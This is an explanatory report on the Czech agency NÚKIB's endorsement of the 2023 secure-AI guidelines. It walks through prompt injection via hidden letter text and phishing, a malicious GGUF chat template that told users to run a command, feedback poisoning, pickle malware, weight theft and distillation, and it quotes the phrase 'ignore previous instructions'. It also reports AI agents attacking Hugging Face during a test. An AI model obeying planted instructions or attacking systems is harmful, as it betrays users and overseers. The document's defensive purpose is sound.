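# NÚKIB and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

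## What NÚKIB signed, and why smaller agencies joined

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development. The guidelines contain 17 voluntary recommendations for protecting AI systems against attackers and leaks of sensitive data. They cover design, development, deployment and operation. Another 21 bodies signed them, including the Czech Republic's National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB).

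### The publication and its signatories

Sources differ by a day on when the guidelines were released. The web address of CISA's notice contains the date 26 November 2023, and the law firm Reed Smith also gives that date. NCSC's launch release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, is dated Monday 27 November, as is the announcement from NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency.

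Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 and 2 November, the UK had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. Claire W, of the NCSC's policy staff, writes in the blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the guidelines rest on a principle stressed at the summit, that developers should build security in from the start. CISA points out, however, that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, not only frontier models. Much of the thinking was also older than the summit. In April 2023, CISA and its partners had issued general advice on secure software, and in June Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had warned against leaving security to be added later.

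NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* lists two lead agencies and 21 partners, a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. Three are from the United States (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. Six of the countries are in the European Union: Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The other twelve are Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The NCSC's launch release lists only 22 bodies because it omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which appears in the document itself.

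Companies and research institutes also helped, and the copy of the guidelines on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center credits 17 of them. They include developers of large models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection), larger technology firms such as Microsoft and IBM, data companies such as Databricks, Scale AI and Palantir, and research bodies including RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and two Stanford programmes. All 17 are listed under "acknowledgements", separately from the agencies, and none of them is a signatory.

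### NÚKIB's mandate and the weight of its signature

NÚKIB, the Czech state's central authority for cybersecurity, has existed since 1 August 2017. According to its *2023 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Czech Republic*, the agency drafts security laws and standards, checks whether regulated organisations comply with them, and handles cyber incidents. It recorded 262 incidents in 2023, the most in any year up to then, but classed 217 of them as less important. NÚKIB also protects classified information in government computer systems and represents the country in international cybersecurity bodies. Signing a joint paper fits most naturally under this international role.

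NÚKIB relies on Czech law when it wants to compel anyone to act. Its activity report, *Zpráva o činnosti 2024*, lists 22 audits and inspections under the Cybersecurity Act. An ordinary one covers about 150 points and takes two to three months. In 15 cases that year, the agency ordered organisations to fix problems its inspectors had found.

Agencies co-seal a document by publishing it under their names and logos, which shows that they endorse it but does not bind them. No signatory promises in the guidelines to apply them to its own systems, enforce them at home or report on progress. In the disclaimer, the agencies provide the information "as is" and state that they "shall not be liable for any loss, injury or damage of any kind", unless the law requires otherwise. The only forward-looking commitment applies to the two lead agencies. Claire W writes that the NCSC and CISA will review the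 guidelines regularly.

The guidelines are advice that the agencies agreed on, and developers were not parties to any agreement. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, nevertheless called them a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers.

It is harder to tell how much of the text NÚKIB helped to write. The disclaimer refers to "authoring organisations", which might suggest that all 23 agencies contributed to the text. But Britain's NCSC credits itself and CISA with developing the guidelines, "in cooperation with" industry experts and the 21 partners. New Zealand's NCSC, another small signatory, also names the British agency as the lead in its announcement, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023). NÚKIB may well have commented on a draft, but no published account credits it with any particular passage.

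### What counts as AI, and what can go wrong with it

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning of all kinds, but not rule-based systems. The guidelines cover a system if it contains a model, which is a software component that lets a computer recognise patterns in data without a person programming the rules, and if it produces predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. They cover a fraud detector that has learned from past transactions, but not a program that blocks every payment above a fixed sum, even if both do much the same job.

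Machine learning gets its own guidance because it is open to attacks that ordinary software is not. These attacks, known as adversarial machine learning, exploit weaknesses particular to machine-learning systems, including in their data, hardware and supply chains. An attacker may want to make the model perform badly, get it to do something the user isn't authorized to do, or extract sensitive information about it. NCSC's two examples are prompt injection and data poisoning. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the input of a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) so that it follows the attacker's instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or user feedback so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Attackers can also steal a model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone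 who copies the weights has the model. AI systems are also exposed to stolen passwords and unpatched servers, like everything else on a network.

The document applies two principles from general software security throughout. "Secure by design" means that makers build security in from the start and take responsibility for their customers' security, and that senior managers treat security as a business priority. "Secure by default" means that a product ships with its safest settings switched on, so that a customer who changes nothing is reasonably protected. The agencies concede that secure by design "requires significant resources" throughout a system's life, but argue that it avoids costly redesigns later.

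### Who answers for security

The central rule of the guidelines is that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. In the simplest arrangement, one provider prepares the data and builds and maintains the system, and a user types something in and gets something back. NCSC notes that this is becoming uncommon, because providers increasingly build other companies' models, data and remote services into their own products. The agencies place the responsibility on providers because users at the end of such a chain rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks.

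Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model requests. An insurer in Brno uses the model to build a claims assistant for its policyholders. Under the guidelines, the model company should build in what protection it can and make the safest option the default. If it cannot remove a risk such as prompt injection, it should tell the insurer what risk the insurer and its customers are accepting, and advise on how to use the model securely. The insurer is a user of the model but also a provider to its policyholders, so it should do the same for them.

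This is a real shift from the usual practice of leaving security to the customer. But a provider who cannot mitigate a risk meets the duty by warning about it, and the guidelines name nobody to decide whether the risk really couldn't be mitigated. A firm could skip a safeguard it finds expensive, issue a warning, and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

The guidelines define "provider" much as EU law does: a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in November 2023 and became law in 2024, has nearly the same words, but it also covers general-purpose AI models and specifies that providers count whether or not they charge money. The resemblance is unlikely to be chance, since the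 guidelines cite a study of the Act and the AI supply chain. The larger difference is that the Act imposes legal duties on providers, including cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, while the guidelines only make recommendations. The Act also has a separate category of "deployer" for organisations that use a system in their work, whereas the guidelines have only providers and users. The overlap was convenient for the six EU countries that signed, because a company that works out whether it is a provider under one text has mostly done so under the other.

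### Why a small agency would sign

NÚKIB is not known to have publicly explained why it signed the AI guidelines. Its research newsletter for that month, *Aktuality ve výzkumu a vývoji v kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2023), has no item on them, which is not very surprising because the newsletter covers grants and laboratory news. The international section of NÚKIB's report on 2023 mentions a joint statement against paying ransoms, which more than 40 nations endorsed, but the report does not mention the AI guidelines anywhere.

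This omission does not show indifference, because NÚKIB warns in the same report that its list of activities is incomplete. The list also leaves out a second joint paper that NÚKIB had publicised on its website only months before. That paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, is CISA's main statement of the secure by design principles. Its first version came out in April 2023 without NÚKIB. NÚKIB was one of eight bodies that joined for the revised version of 16 October, six weeks before the AI guidelines, according to its *CISA, U.S. and International Partners Announce Updated Secure by Design Principles* (2023). The AI guidelines recommend that providers follow the same principles, so signing them in November was a small further step for NÚKIB.

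NÚKIB gave a reason for endorsing the October paper. Its director, Lukáš Kintr, thanked CISA for the cooperation and mentioned the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that was then passing through the EU institutions. He said the joint endorsement aimed to strengthen resilience and protect citizens and critical infrastructure "across the continents". This is press-release language, but the specific reference to the Act suggests that NÚKIB thought the American paper and European law had similar aims. It is a fairly safe inference that NÚKIB saw the AI guidelines the same way. Four other motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

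**Shared expertise** is the obvious reason to join. At the end of 2024, NÚKIB had 373 budgeted posts, 365 of them filled, and an approved budget for the year of about CZK 611 million. Besides any work on AI, its staff dealt with 268 incidents that year, generated nearly 54,000 cryptographic keys and passwords for the state, worked on a new cybersecurity law and prepared for the secure service of the Galileo satellite system. The research projects in the agency's activity report mostly concern encryption devices and the protection of classified information. In the report's foreword, Kintr wrote that the agency could not compete with private employers on pay, and listed AI among the year's new challenges. NÚKIB could hardly have assembled engineers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft on its own to advise it on model security.

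The guidelines are public, which weakens this explanation. The agencies released them under a marking that places no limit on sharing, so NÚKIB could have read, translated and recommended them without signing. Expertise is a reason to sign only if partners learn something during the drafting, and there is some sign that they do. When South Korea's internet security agency joined the October paper, its vice president, Choi Kwang Hee, said that reviewing the text had given insight into how the other agencies thought, and announced a Korean version. Whether NÚKIB gained anything similar from the AI guidelines is unknown.

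The wish to send **a common message to foreign vendors** is better supported by what other small signatories have said. The Czech market is small, and a request from Brno alone will not change how an American company configures its products, but the same request from eighteen countries might. Commenting on the October paper, Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's cyber directorate, said he wanted responsibility to move from the end user to manufacturers and service providers, and promised to encourage Israeli manufacturers to adopt the paper. David Koh of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency said that security should not be an "optional extra". Lisa Fong of New Zealand's NCSC called the joint release of the AI guidelines vital to "establishing a common understanding of cyber risks, vulnerabilities, and mitigation strategies".

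During 2023, NÚKIB was drafting a mechanism to screen technology suppliers to strategically important infrastructure and restrict the risky ones. It also took an active part in negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges makers of software and hardware to meet security requirements throughout a product's life. For an EU member, the Act is a stronger instrument than the joint message, because vendors have more reason to fear a regulation than a set of guidelines with 23 signatories. The guidelines could still be useful for AI in the years before such laws apply, and for showing companies outside the EU that their own governments want the same thing.

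**Ties with allies** are the explanation that best fits the Czech record. In 2024 NÚKIB had seven staff abroad, in Washington, Tel Aviv, Canberra, Tallinn and Brussels. The first four cities are in countries whose agencies signed the guidelines. In March 2024 Prague hosted the first United States–Czech Republic Cyber Dialogue, which covered AI and quantum technology and which NÚKIB describes as the two governments' largest consultation on cybersecurity so far. That year, a warning from American partners and quick exchange between response teams allowed NÚKIB to protect a Czech organisation from a ransomware attack. An agency that depends on partners for such warnings has good reason to agree when they ask it to co-sign a document.

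The dialogue is limited evidence, because it took place four months after the signature and only the involvement of the same governments connects the two. NÚKIB also backs documents from outside Washington and London. In 2024 it expressed support for a position paper by four European security authorities on quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to exchange encryption keys. It also joined a statement urging organisations to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that a quantum computer could not break. On technical subjects like these, a mid-sized agency gains from taking a position jointly with larger ones. NÚKIB seems to co-sign documents regularly, and the AI guidelines are one example.

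Joining took little work, which made all of this easier. The guidelines give signatories no tasks, so the only work is what an agency's experts do on the draft and whatever the agency chooses to do afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) put the guidelines on its website on the day of the launch. New Zealand's agency issued a statement and connected the guidelines to advice on generative AI that it had helped write for the country's public service that July. NÚKIB had added a short introduction to CISA's press release for the October paper and posted the two together, which must have taken little time.

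The low effort of signing cannot be the whole explanation, because most agencies in a position to sign did not. Twenty-one of the EU's 27 member states are missing from the list. The Dutch cybersecurity authority is not among the 23 signatories, even though it had co-sealed the secure by design paper from the first version in April 2023 and so had no evident objection to the principles. The Dutch may have declined, or they may not have been asked; the lead agencies have not explained how they chose their partners. If invitations went mainly to agencies that already worked closely with the UK and US, then the Czech signature is evidence of a relationship that existed before November 2023 at least as much as of any Czech view about AI.

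## What the guidelines ask for in design and development

Eight of the 17 guidelines apply before an AI system goes into service, four to its design and four to its development. They describe a provider who has already taken the recommended measures ("You know where your assets reside") and mostly don't explain how to take them.

In a hypothetical case, a Czech city office receives several hundred letters a week from residents and wants an AI assistant to summarise each one for a clerk and file it with the right department. The office did not build the underlying language model, but it counts as a provider because it puts the assistant into service under its own name.

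### Staff awareness and threat modelling

Under the guideline on staff awareness, an organisation's senior leaders should understand the threats to AI and the defences against them. Data scientists and developers should keep up with new attacks and failures, developers should train in secure coding, and users should get guidance on the risks.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, that many security specialists mistake prompt injection for a relative of SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the resident's letter as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never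 have a complete fix. A city IT manager who doesn't understand this may look for a patch that does not exist. The guideline doesn't specify what the training should contain or how an office would know that it had worked.

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would follow. NCSC asks providers to consider the effects on users and on society as well as on themselves, to include the case where a component simply behaves unexpectedly, and to document their decisions. A short threat model for the city office might read:

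- A resident hides an instruction in a letter, perhaps in white text, and the assistant misfiles other people's letters or reveals their contents.
- The publisher of the model has put hostile code in the file, and the code runs on the city's network.
- Somebody submits skewed ratings of the summaries, and the next version of the assistant plays down certain complaints.
- A thief copies the assistant's logs, which contain the letters.
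- Nobody attacks, but a summary omits the date by which the office must reply.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

The agencies also warned in 2023 that AI itself would enable automated attacks, and that has happened. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, confirmed an attack powered by an AI agent in July 2026. In November an AI agent uploaded a fake language model to the site that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys. It stole its operator's keys during a test, according to *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

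The guideline sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. An office could list all five threats, accept every one and still follow the guideline.

### An external model or a downloaded one

The guideline on designing for security alongside function and performance is the longest of the eight. Its first step is to consider whether AI suits the task. For example, if half the letters an office receives are on standard forms with a form number, an ordinary program can file those, and instructions written in a letter can't stop it from doing so.

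For the rest, the office has to choose between sending letters to a company's model through an API and running a downloaded model on its own machines.

| | External API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the letters go | To the provider's servers | Nowhere outside the office |
| What the office checks first | The provider's own security | The file, its publisher and the software that loads it |
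| Who maintains the model | The provider | The office |
| Main added risk | A leak or misuse of letters at the provider | Hostile code on the city's network |
| Prompt injection | Possible | Possible |

For external APIs, the guidelines suggest requiring users to log in and confirm before sending anything sensitive. Nearly every letter to a city office is sensitive, and a clerk who confirms several hundred a week will soon stop reading the prompt. Automatically removing names and birth numbers before sending the text would probably protect residents better.

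The agencies tell providers to treat model files downloaded from outside as "untrusted third-party code", since these files can contain instructions as well as numbers. Many programs store models using pickle, the standard Python format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a list of instructions, and that a small interpreter inside Python follows them to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions fetch a function by name and others call it, so an attacker can write a file that calls the function for running operating-system commands. The commands run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it, and normally with all the rights of the person who loaded it.

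The agencies recommend scanning such files and loading them in isolation, for example in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the network. Isolation is the stronger measure. Scanners look for functions listed as dangerous, and Kellas and colleagues got two malicious models past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by calling a listed function indirectly.

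Safer formats exist, such as Hugging Face's SafeTensors, released in 2022, which stores only a model's weights. But in March 2025, 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, now has a restricted loader that allows only approved functions, but it blocked at least one model in about 15% of a sample of popular pickle-only repositories. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes each library's source code to determine what a harmless model needs to do and blocks everything else. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

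Models that avoid pickle can still carry malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, all in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file which loading software does not read. Days later, the attacker rewrote the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and formats each message into the text the model reads. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, and that command unpacked the hidden program.

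Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, and the number of downloads doesn't show how many people were harmed. The method matters more than these numbers, because sandboxing the loading step gives little protection when nothing hostile runs until a person starts it by hand. SafeTensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file. The city office would need to read the template, keep a fixed copy of the version it had checked, and tell clerks never to run a command the assistant shows them.

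An attacker can also manipulate a model through user feedback, though more slowly. Suppose the office retrained its assistant every month on residents' ratings of its summaries, adjusting the weights so that highly rated answers became more likely. A property company with a hundred accounts could give top marks to every summary that played down objections to its building, and the model would learn to play them down, without the company ever having access to the office's servers. The guidelines ask for "appropriate checks and sanitisation" of such data because "training data defines system behaviour", but give no example of a sufficient check. The office could accept corrections only from logged-in clerks and test each new version on a fixed set of letters, or, better still, not retrain the assistant on feedback at all.

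### What the assistant may do

Two short items in the same guideline provide most of the protection against a hostile letter. The first is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. A clerk in the parks department, for example, should be able to open summaries of letters about parks and no others. The second covers AI components that trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to another system. For these components, the agencies ask for "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the model if necessary.

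Those fail-safes can be AI or ordinary software, and the agencies express no preference. David C argues in a post that protection should rest mainly on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, because a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss endless rewordings. The post also passes on the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a resident has no right to close a neighbour's case, so an assistant reading the resident's letter should not be able to close it either.

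Suppose a letter about noise from a bar contains an instruction, in white text, to mark all complaints about the bar as resolved and leave them out of the summaries. In a careless design, one assistant reads the whole mailbox and can edit every record. If the model follows the instruction, it marks the complaints as resolved and the clerk sees a summary that omits them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to contain this. A separate copy of the model reads each document. It has no tools, cannot see the other documents, and may return only a tightly limited answer. For the city office, each copy would return a summary and one department from a fixed list. An ordinary program would check that the department was on the list and then move that one letter. It would have no function for closing cases,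 deleting letters or sending email.

The white text may still mislead the model, but at worst it causes its own letter to be misfiled or badly summarized. The sender could have done much the same by writing a misleading letter. The summary remains a weak point because it is free text that a clerk may believe. The office should show it next to the original, without working links, and never pass it to another model that can take actions. It should also record the date of every letter before the assistant processes it, so that a misfiled letter does not miss its deadline.

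The alternative, having a clerk approve each action, works better for rare and serious steps than for several hundred routine filings a week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

There is some evidence that designs of this kind work better than trying to make the model more careful. *Can CaMeLs Talk? (2026)* reports on CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the work and another, which cannot change the plan, reads the untrusted text. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than labeling untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions after it, with only a modest loss of usefulness.

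### Choosing a model

The guideline on model choice lists considerations for the provider to balance, including the model's size and structure, how well it suits the task, how well people can explain its outputs, the quality of its training data, where its components come from, and whether it is worth training it to resist attacks. The agencies note that a simpler, more transparent model may have advantages over a large one that is hard to interpret.

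For the city office, this could mean splitting the job. A small classifier trained on past letters can choose the department, because it can only output a name from the list. Odd wording can make it choose the wrong name, but it cannot follow an instruction or write an email. Staff can also check which words led to a decision. The language model is then needed only for the summaries and has no part in filing. If the classifier is less accurate, it may misfile more letters, and the guideline includes no method for weighing that against the gain in security.

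Choosing among language models is harder, since their resistance to injection varies widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. An attack normally counted only if the model did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, similar to the city office's problem, a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the best model and 8.5% against the worst, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for one-step attacks, not a forecast of how often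 attacks happen.

Models have improved since. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for its Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark drawn from such contests. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. In a separate test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models. With 200 tries at each task, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once on 31 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 with Anthropic's extra detectors switched on.

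The ranking of models also depends on the test. In the benchmark figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, a model from a lower tier of Anthropic's range, with 2.0% against 5.9% after 15 tries. But against the automated attacker, with both models set to reason before answering, Opus 5 failed in 27 tasks and Sonnet 5 in seven. An office that weighed security when choosing a model, as the guideline recommends, could defend either choice. Either way, it would still need the limits on actions, because a city office cannot stop people from writing to it repeatedly.

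### The four development guidelines

The supply chain guideline asks providers to hold suppliers of AI components to the standards they apply to other software, and to keep checking those suppliers throughout the system's life. Components should be well documented and come from "verified" developers. For critical systems, providers should have an alternative ready. In the city office, clerks could file by hand.

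A single check at download is not enough, because the attacker behind the malicious GGUF models changed the template after people had already downloaded the files. The fake model described by ThreatRoundup had a settings file that pointed to the attacker's own code, which ran before any weights loaded if the user had allowed the model to run its own code. The office should leave that option off. Hugging Face disabled the attacker's 13 repositories the same day, and researchers found no real victims, but the site had shown no warning for one of the models. The guideline does not explain who verifies a developer, or how.

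Under the next guideline, providers should identify, track and protect their assets, including models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and the results of safety assessments. Logs need protection because they record what people typed. In the city office they would hold residents' addresses, illnesses and disputes with neighbours, so an attacker could learn as much from the log as from the mailbox. The standing prompt, which is the office's instructions to the model, shows an attacker which rules to get around. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers, unlike their contestants, would first have to find out details such as the names of an agent's tools. Attackers could find such details in a stolen prompt or log.

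The agencies also want providers to be able to return to a "known good state" after an attack. The office would therefore keep old versions of its model, prompt and list of departments. The guideline does not specify how long to keep logs, an awkward omission because keeping them longer helps investigators but also gives a thief more to take.

The third development guideline covers documentation, which helps people find out later what went wrong. The agencies want records of where training data came from, what the system is for, its limits and safeguards, how it might fail, and when to review it. They suggest model cards and software bills of materials as formats. A model card is a short description of a model, typically covering its purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. A software bill of materials lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers. If researchers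 find a flaw in a library that loads models, an organization with this list can check within minutes whether it uses that library.

Neither a model card nor a list of components proves that a model is safe. The publisher writes the model card and could lie in it, and a list of components wouldn't reveal a program hidden after the weights. The agencies don't require a particular format for these records or ask providers to show them to anyone.

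The last of the eight guidelines concerns technical debt, the later problems caused by shortcuts that engineers take to finish sooner. The agencies expect AI systems to accumulate a lot of it because development moves fast and the field lacks settled protocols. They ask providers to track it and to plan for the system's retirement.

Kellas and colleagues found that the makers of flair, a library for analysing text, had switched off PyTorch's restricted loader because their models would not load with it. This kept the models working but removed a protection for every user. Projects that move to SafeTensors often keep the old pickle file as well for compatibility, so the old danger remains. If the city office used such a library to meet a launch date, it should record the shortcut, name someone to fix it and set a deadline. The guideline calls for something like this record but sets no limit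 on how long a known weakness may remain.

### No thresholds, priorities or tests

The advice has held up well as a list of things to worry about, but it offers little to measure compliance against. The word "appropriate" appears six times in the guideline on system design, and the provider decides what it means each time. A city office whose AI assistant processes each letter in isolation could say it had applied appropriate restrictions, but so could an office that gave its assistant the whole mailbox and only told it to ignore instructions in letters.

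The agencies barely rank the measures. They do say providers should treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could leak confidential information or cause serious damage, disruption or legal trouble. But almost everything in a city office's mailbox is confidential, so a small IT team following this rule would treat almost every risk as critical and still not know what to do first.

Leaving numbers out is defensible, because the guidelines cover fraud detectors as well as chatbots, and the agencies acknowledge that not every item applies directly to every organisation. A maximum success rate for prompt injection, set in 2023, would also have become outdated. But some tests need no numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. An inspector could check this by reading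 the list of functions the assistant can call. NÚKIB's inspectors audit organisations point by point under Czech law, but to audit against these eight guidelines they would first have to write the points themselves.

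## What the guidelines ask for in deployment and operation

The other nine guidelines apply once a system is ready for use. Five cover deployment and four cover operation and maintenance. The city office has already chosen a model and restricted what its assistant can do with a letter. It now has to keep the assistant running safely for years.

### Infrastructure and stolen weights

Under the infrastructure guideline, providers should control access to their APIs, models, data and training pipelines, and should keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. The NCSC applies this to research and development as well as to the live service, and two incidents in 2026 support that choice.

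Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a job that exposed customer data (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Earlier that month, intruders using Fireworks' internal credentials had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

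In the other incident, in July, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. The test environment evidently ran without those guardrails.

An intruder who reaches a machine holding a model's weights can steal the model directly by copying them. The thief can then run the copy anywhere, strip out its safeguards and practise attacks on it in private, and the owner cannot take it back. The defence is ordinary security, which includes giving few accounts access to the weights and limiting what leaves the network. The model's size also helps a little, because 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each fill about 140 gigabytes, and a transfer that large is hard to hide on a quiet network.

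If the city office uses an external API, its access key is worth stealing, whereas a public model that it runs itself is already available to anyone. Greig reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant have investigated criminals who run large models at their victims' expense, with charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A spending limit on the key would cap the loss.

### Copying a model by querying it

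Attackers can also copy a model without access to the machines it runs on. They send it many inputs, record the outputs, and build a second model that behaves the same way. The guidelines cite an early demonstration, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), in which the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services.

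Their simplest attack worked on logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

The services returned $p$ to many decimal places. Calculating $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ inverts the logistic function and leaves $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$, so each query gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknown numbers, so $d+1$ queries are normally enough to find them all, or three for a loan model that uses only income and age.

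On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Their largest attack on Amazon and BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, and would have cost between 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Returning only the answer, without probabilities, made the attacks slower, in some cases by up to 100 times, but the copies still matched on more than 99% of inputs. This supports the design guidelines' advice not to give users unnecessary detail, but also shows that the advice achieves little alone.

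Large language models have billions of weights and mostly return text, so attackers can't solve for the whole model this way. But *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) notes that researchers used queries to recover part of some production models in 2024. The usual method today is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

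Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. The average of some 670 exchanges per account would not look odd for a programmer. Anthropic found that single prompts often seemed harmless, and that the pattern emerged only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

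In September 2026 three of the guidelines' signatories, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain its AI models.

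The 2023 text asks for "controls on the query interface" but doesn't describe any. The 2026 advisory is more specific and recommends watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The last measure is hard to reconcile with "radical transparency", one of the guidelines' own principles, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

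It may not work reliably either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against six ways of copying a language model in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* One method of altering answers hampered one attack but had little effect on two others. Two of the detectors recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates, but questions drawn from existing collections of chats and exam problems looked much like normal traffic. However, most of these tests used only 1,000 queries, and a campaign of millions gives detectors more evidence. A signal too weak to notice in one query can build up over many, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains.

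### Hashes and signatures

Attackers may also tamper with a model. The NCSC asks providers to share cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files and datasets "as soon as the model is trained", so that recipients can check that the files have not been altered.

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one of a model's 70 billion weights produces a completely different string. The city office downloads the model, computes the hash itself and compares it with the published one. If the two differ, the file has been damaged or tampered with since the publisher hashed it, and the office should not load it.

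A hash on the same web page as the file gives weak protection, since an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key. The recipient then recomputes the hash and checks the signature, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for the signing system Sigstore. Anyone who steals the key can sign a malicious model, which is why NCSC calls good key management essential. Some publishers sign their models. Nvidia signs all those it publishes in its own catalogue, according to a source cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

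Neither method shows whether the file was safe to begin with. If an attacker poisons the training data before the publisher hashes the finished model, the poisoned model will pass every later check. A signature also covers only what the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings files, and recommends signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs. That would stop an outsider from rewriting a chat template, but it would not have stopped the attacker behind the malicious GGUF models, who published them and could have signed the new template as well.

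### What differential privacy offers

Queries can expose training data too. Suppose the city office trained its small classifier on 10,000 old letters. An attacker might be able to work out from the classifier's answers whether a particular person's letter was among them. For very sensitive uses, NCSC mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result is nearly the same whether or not any one record was in the data.

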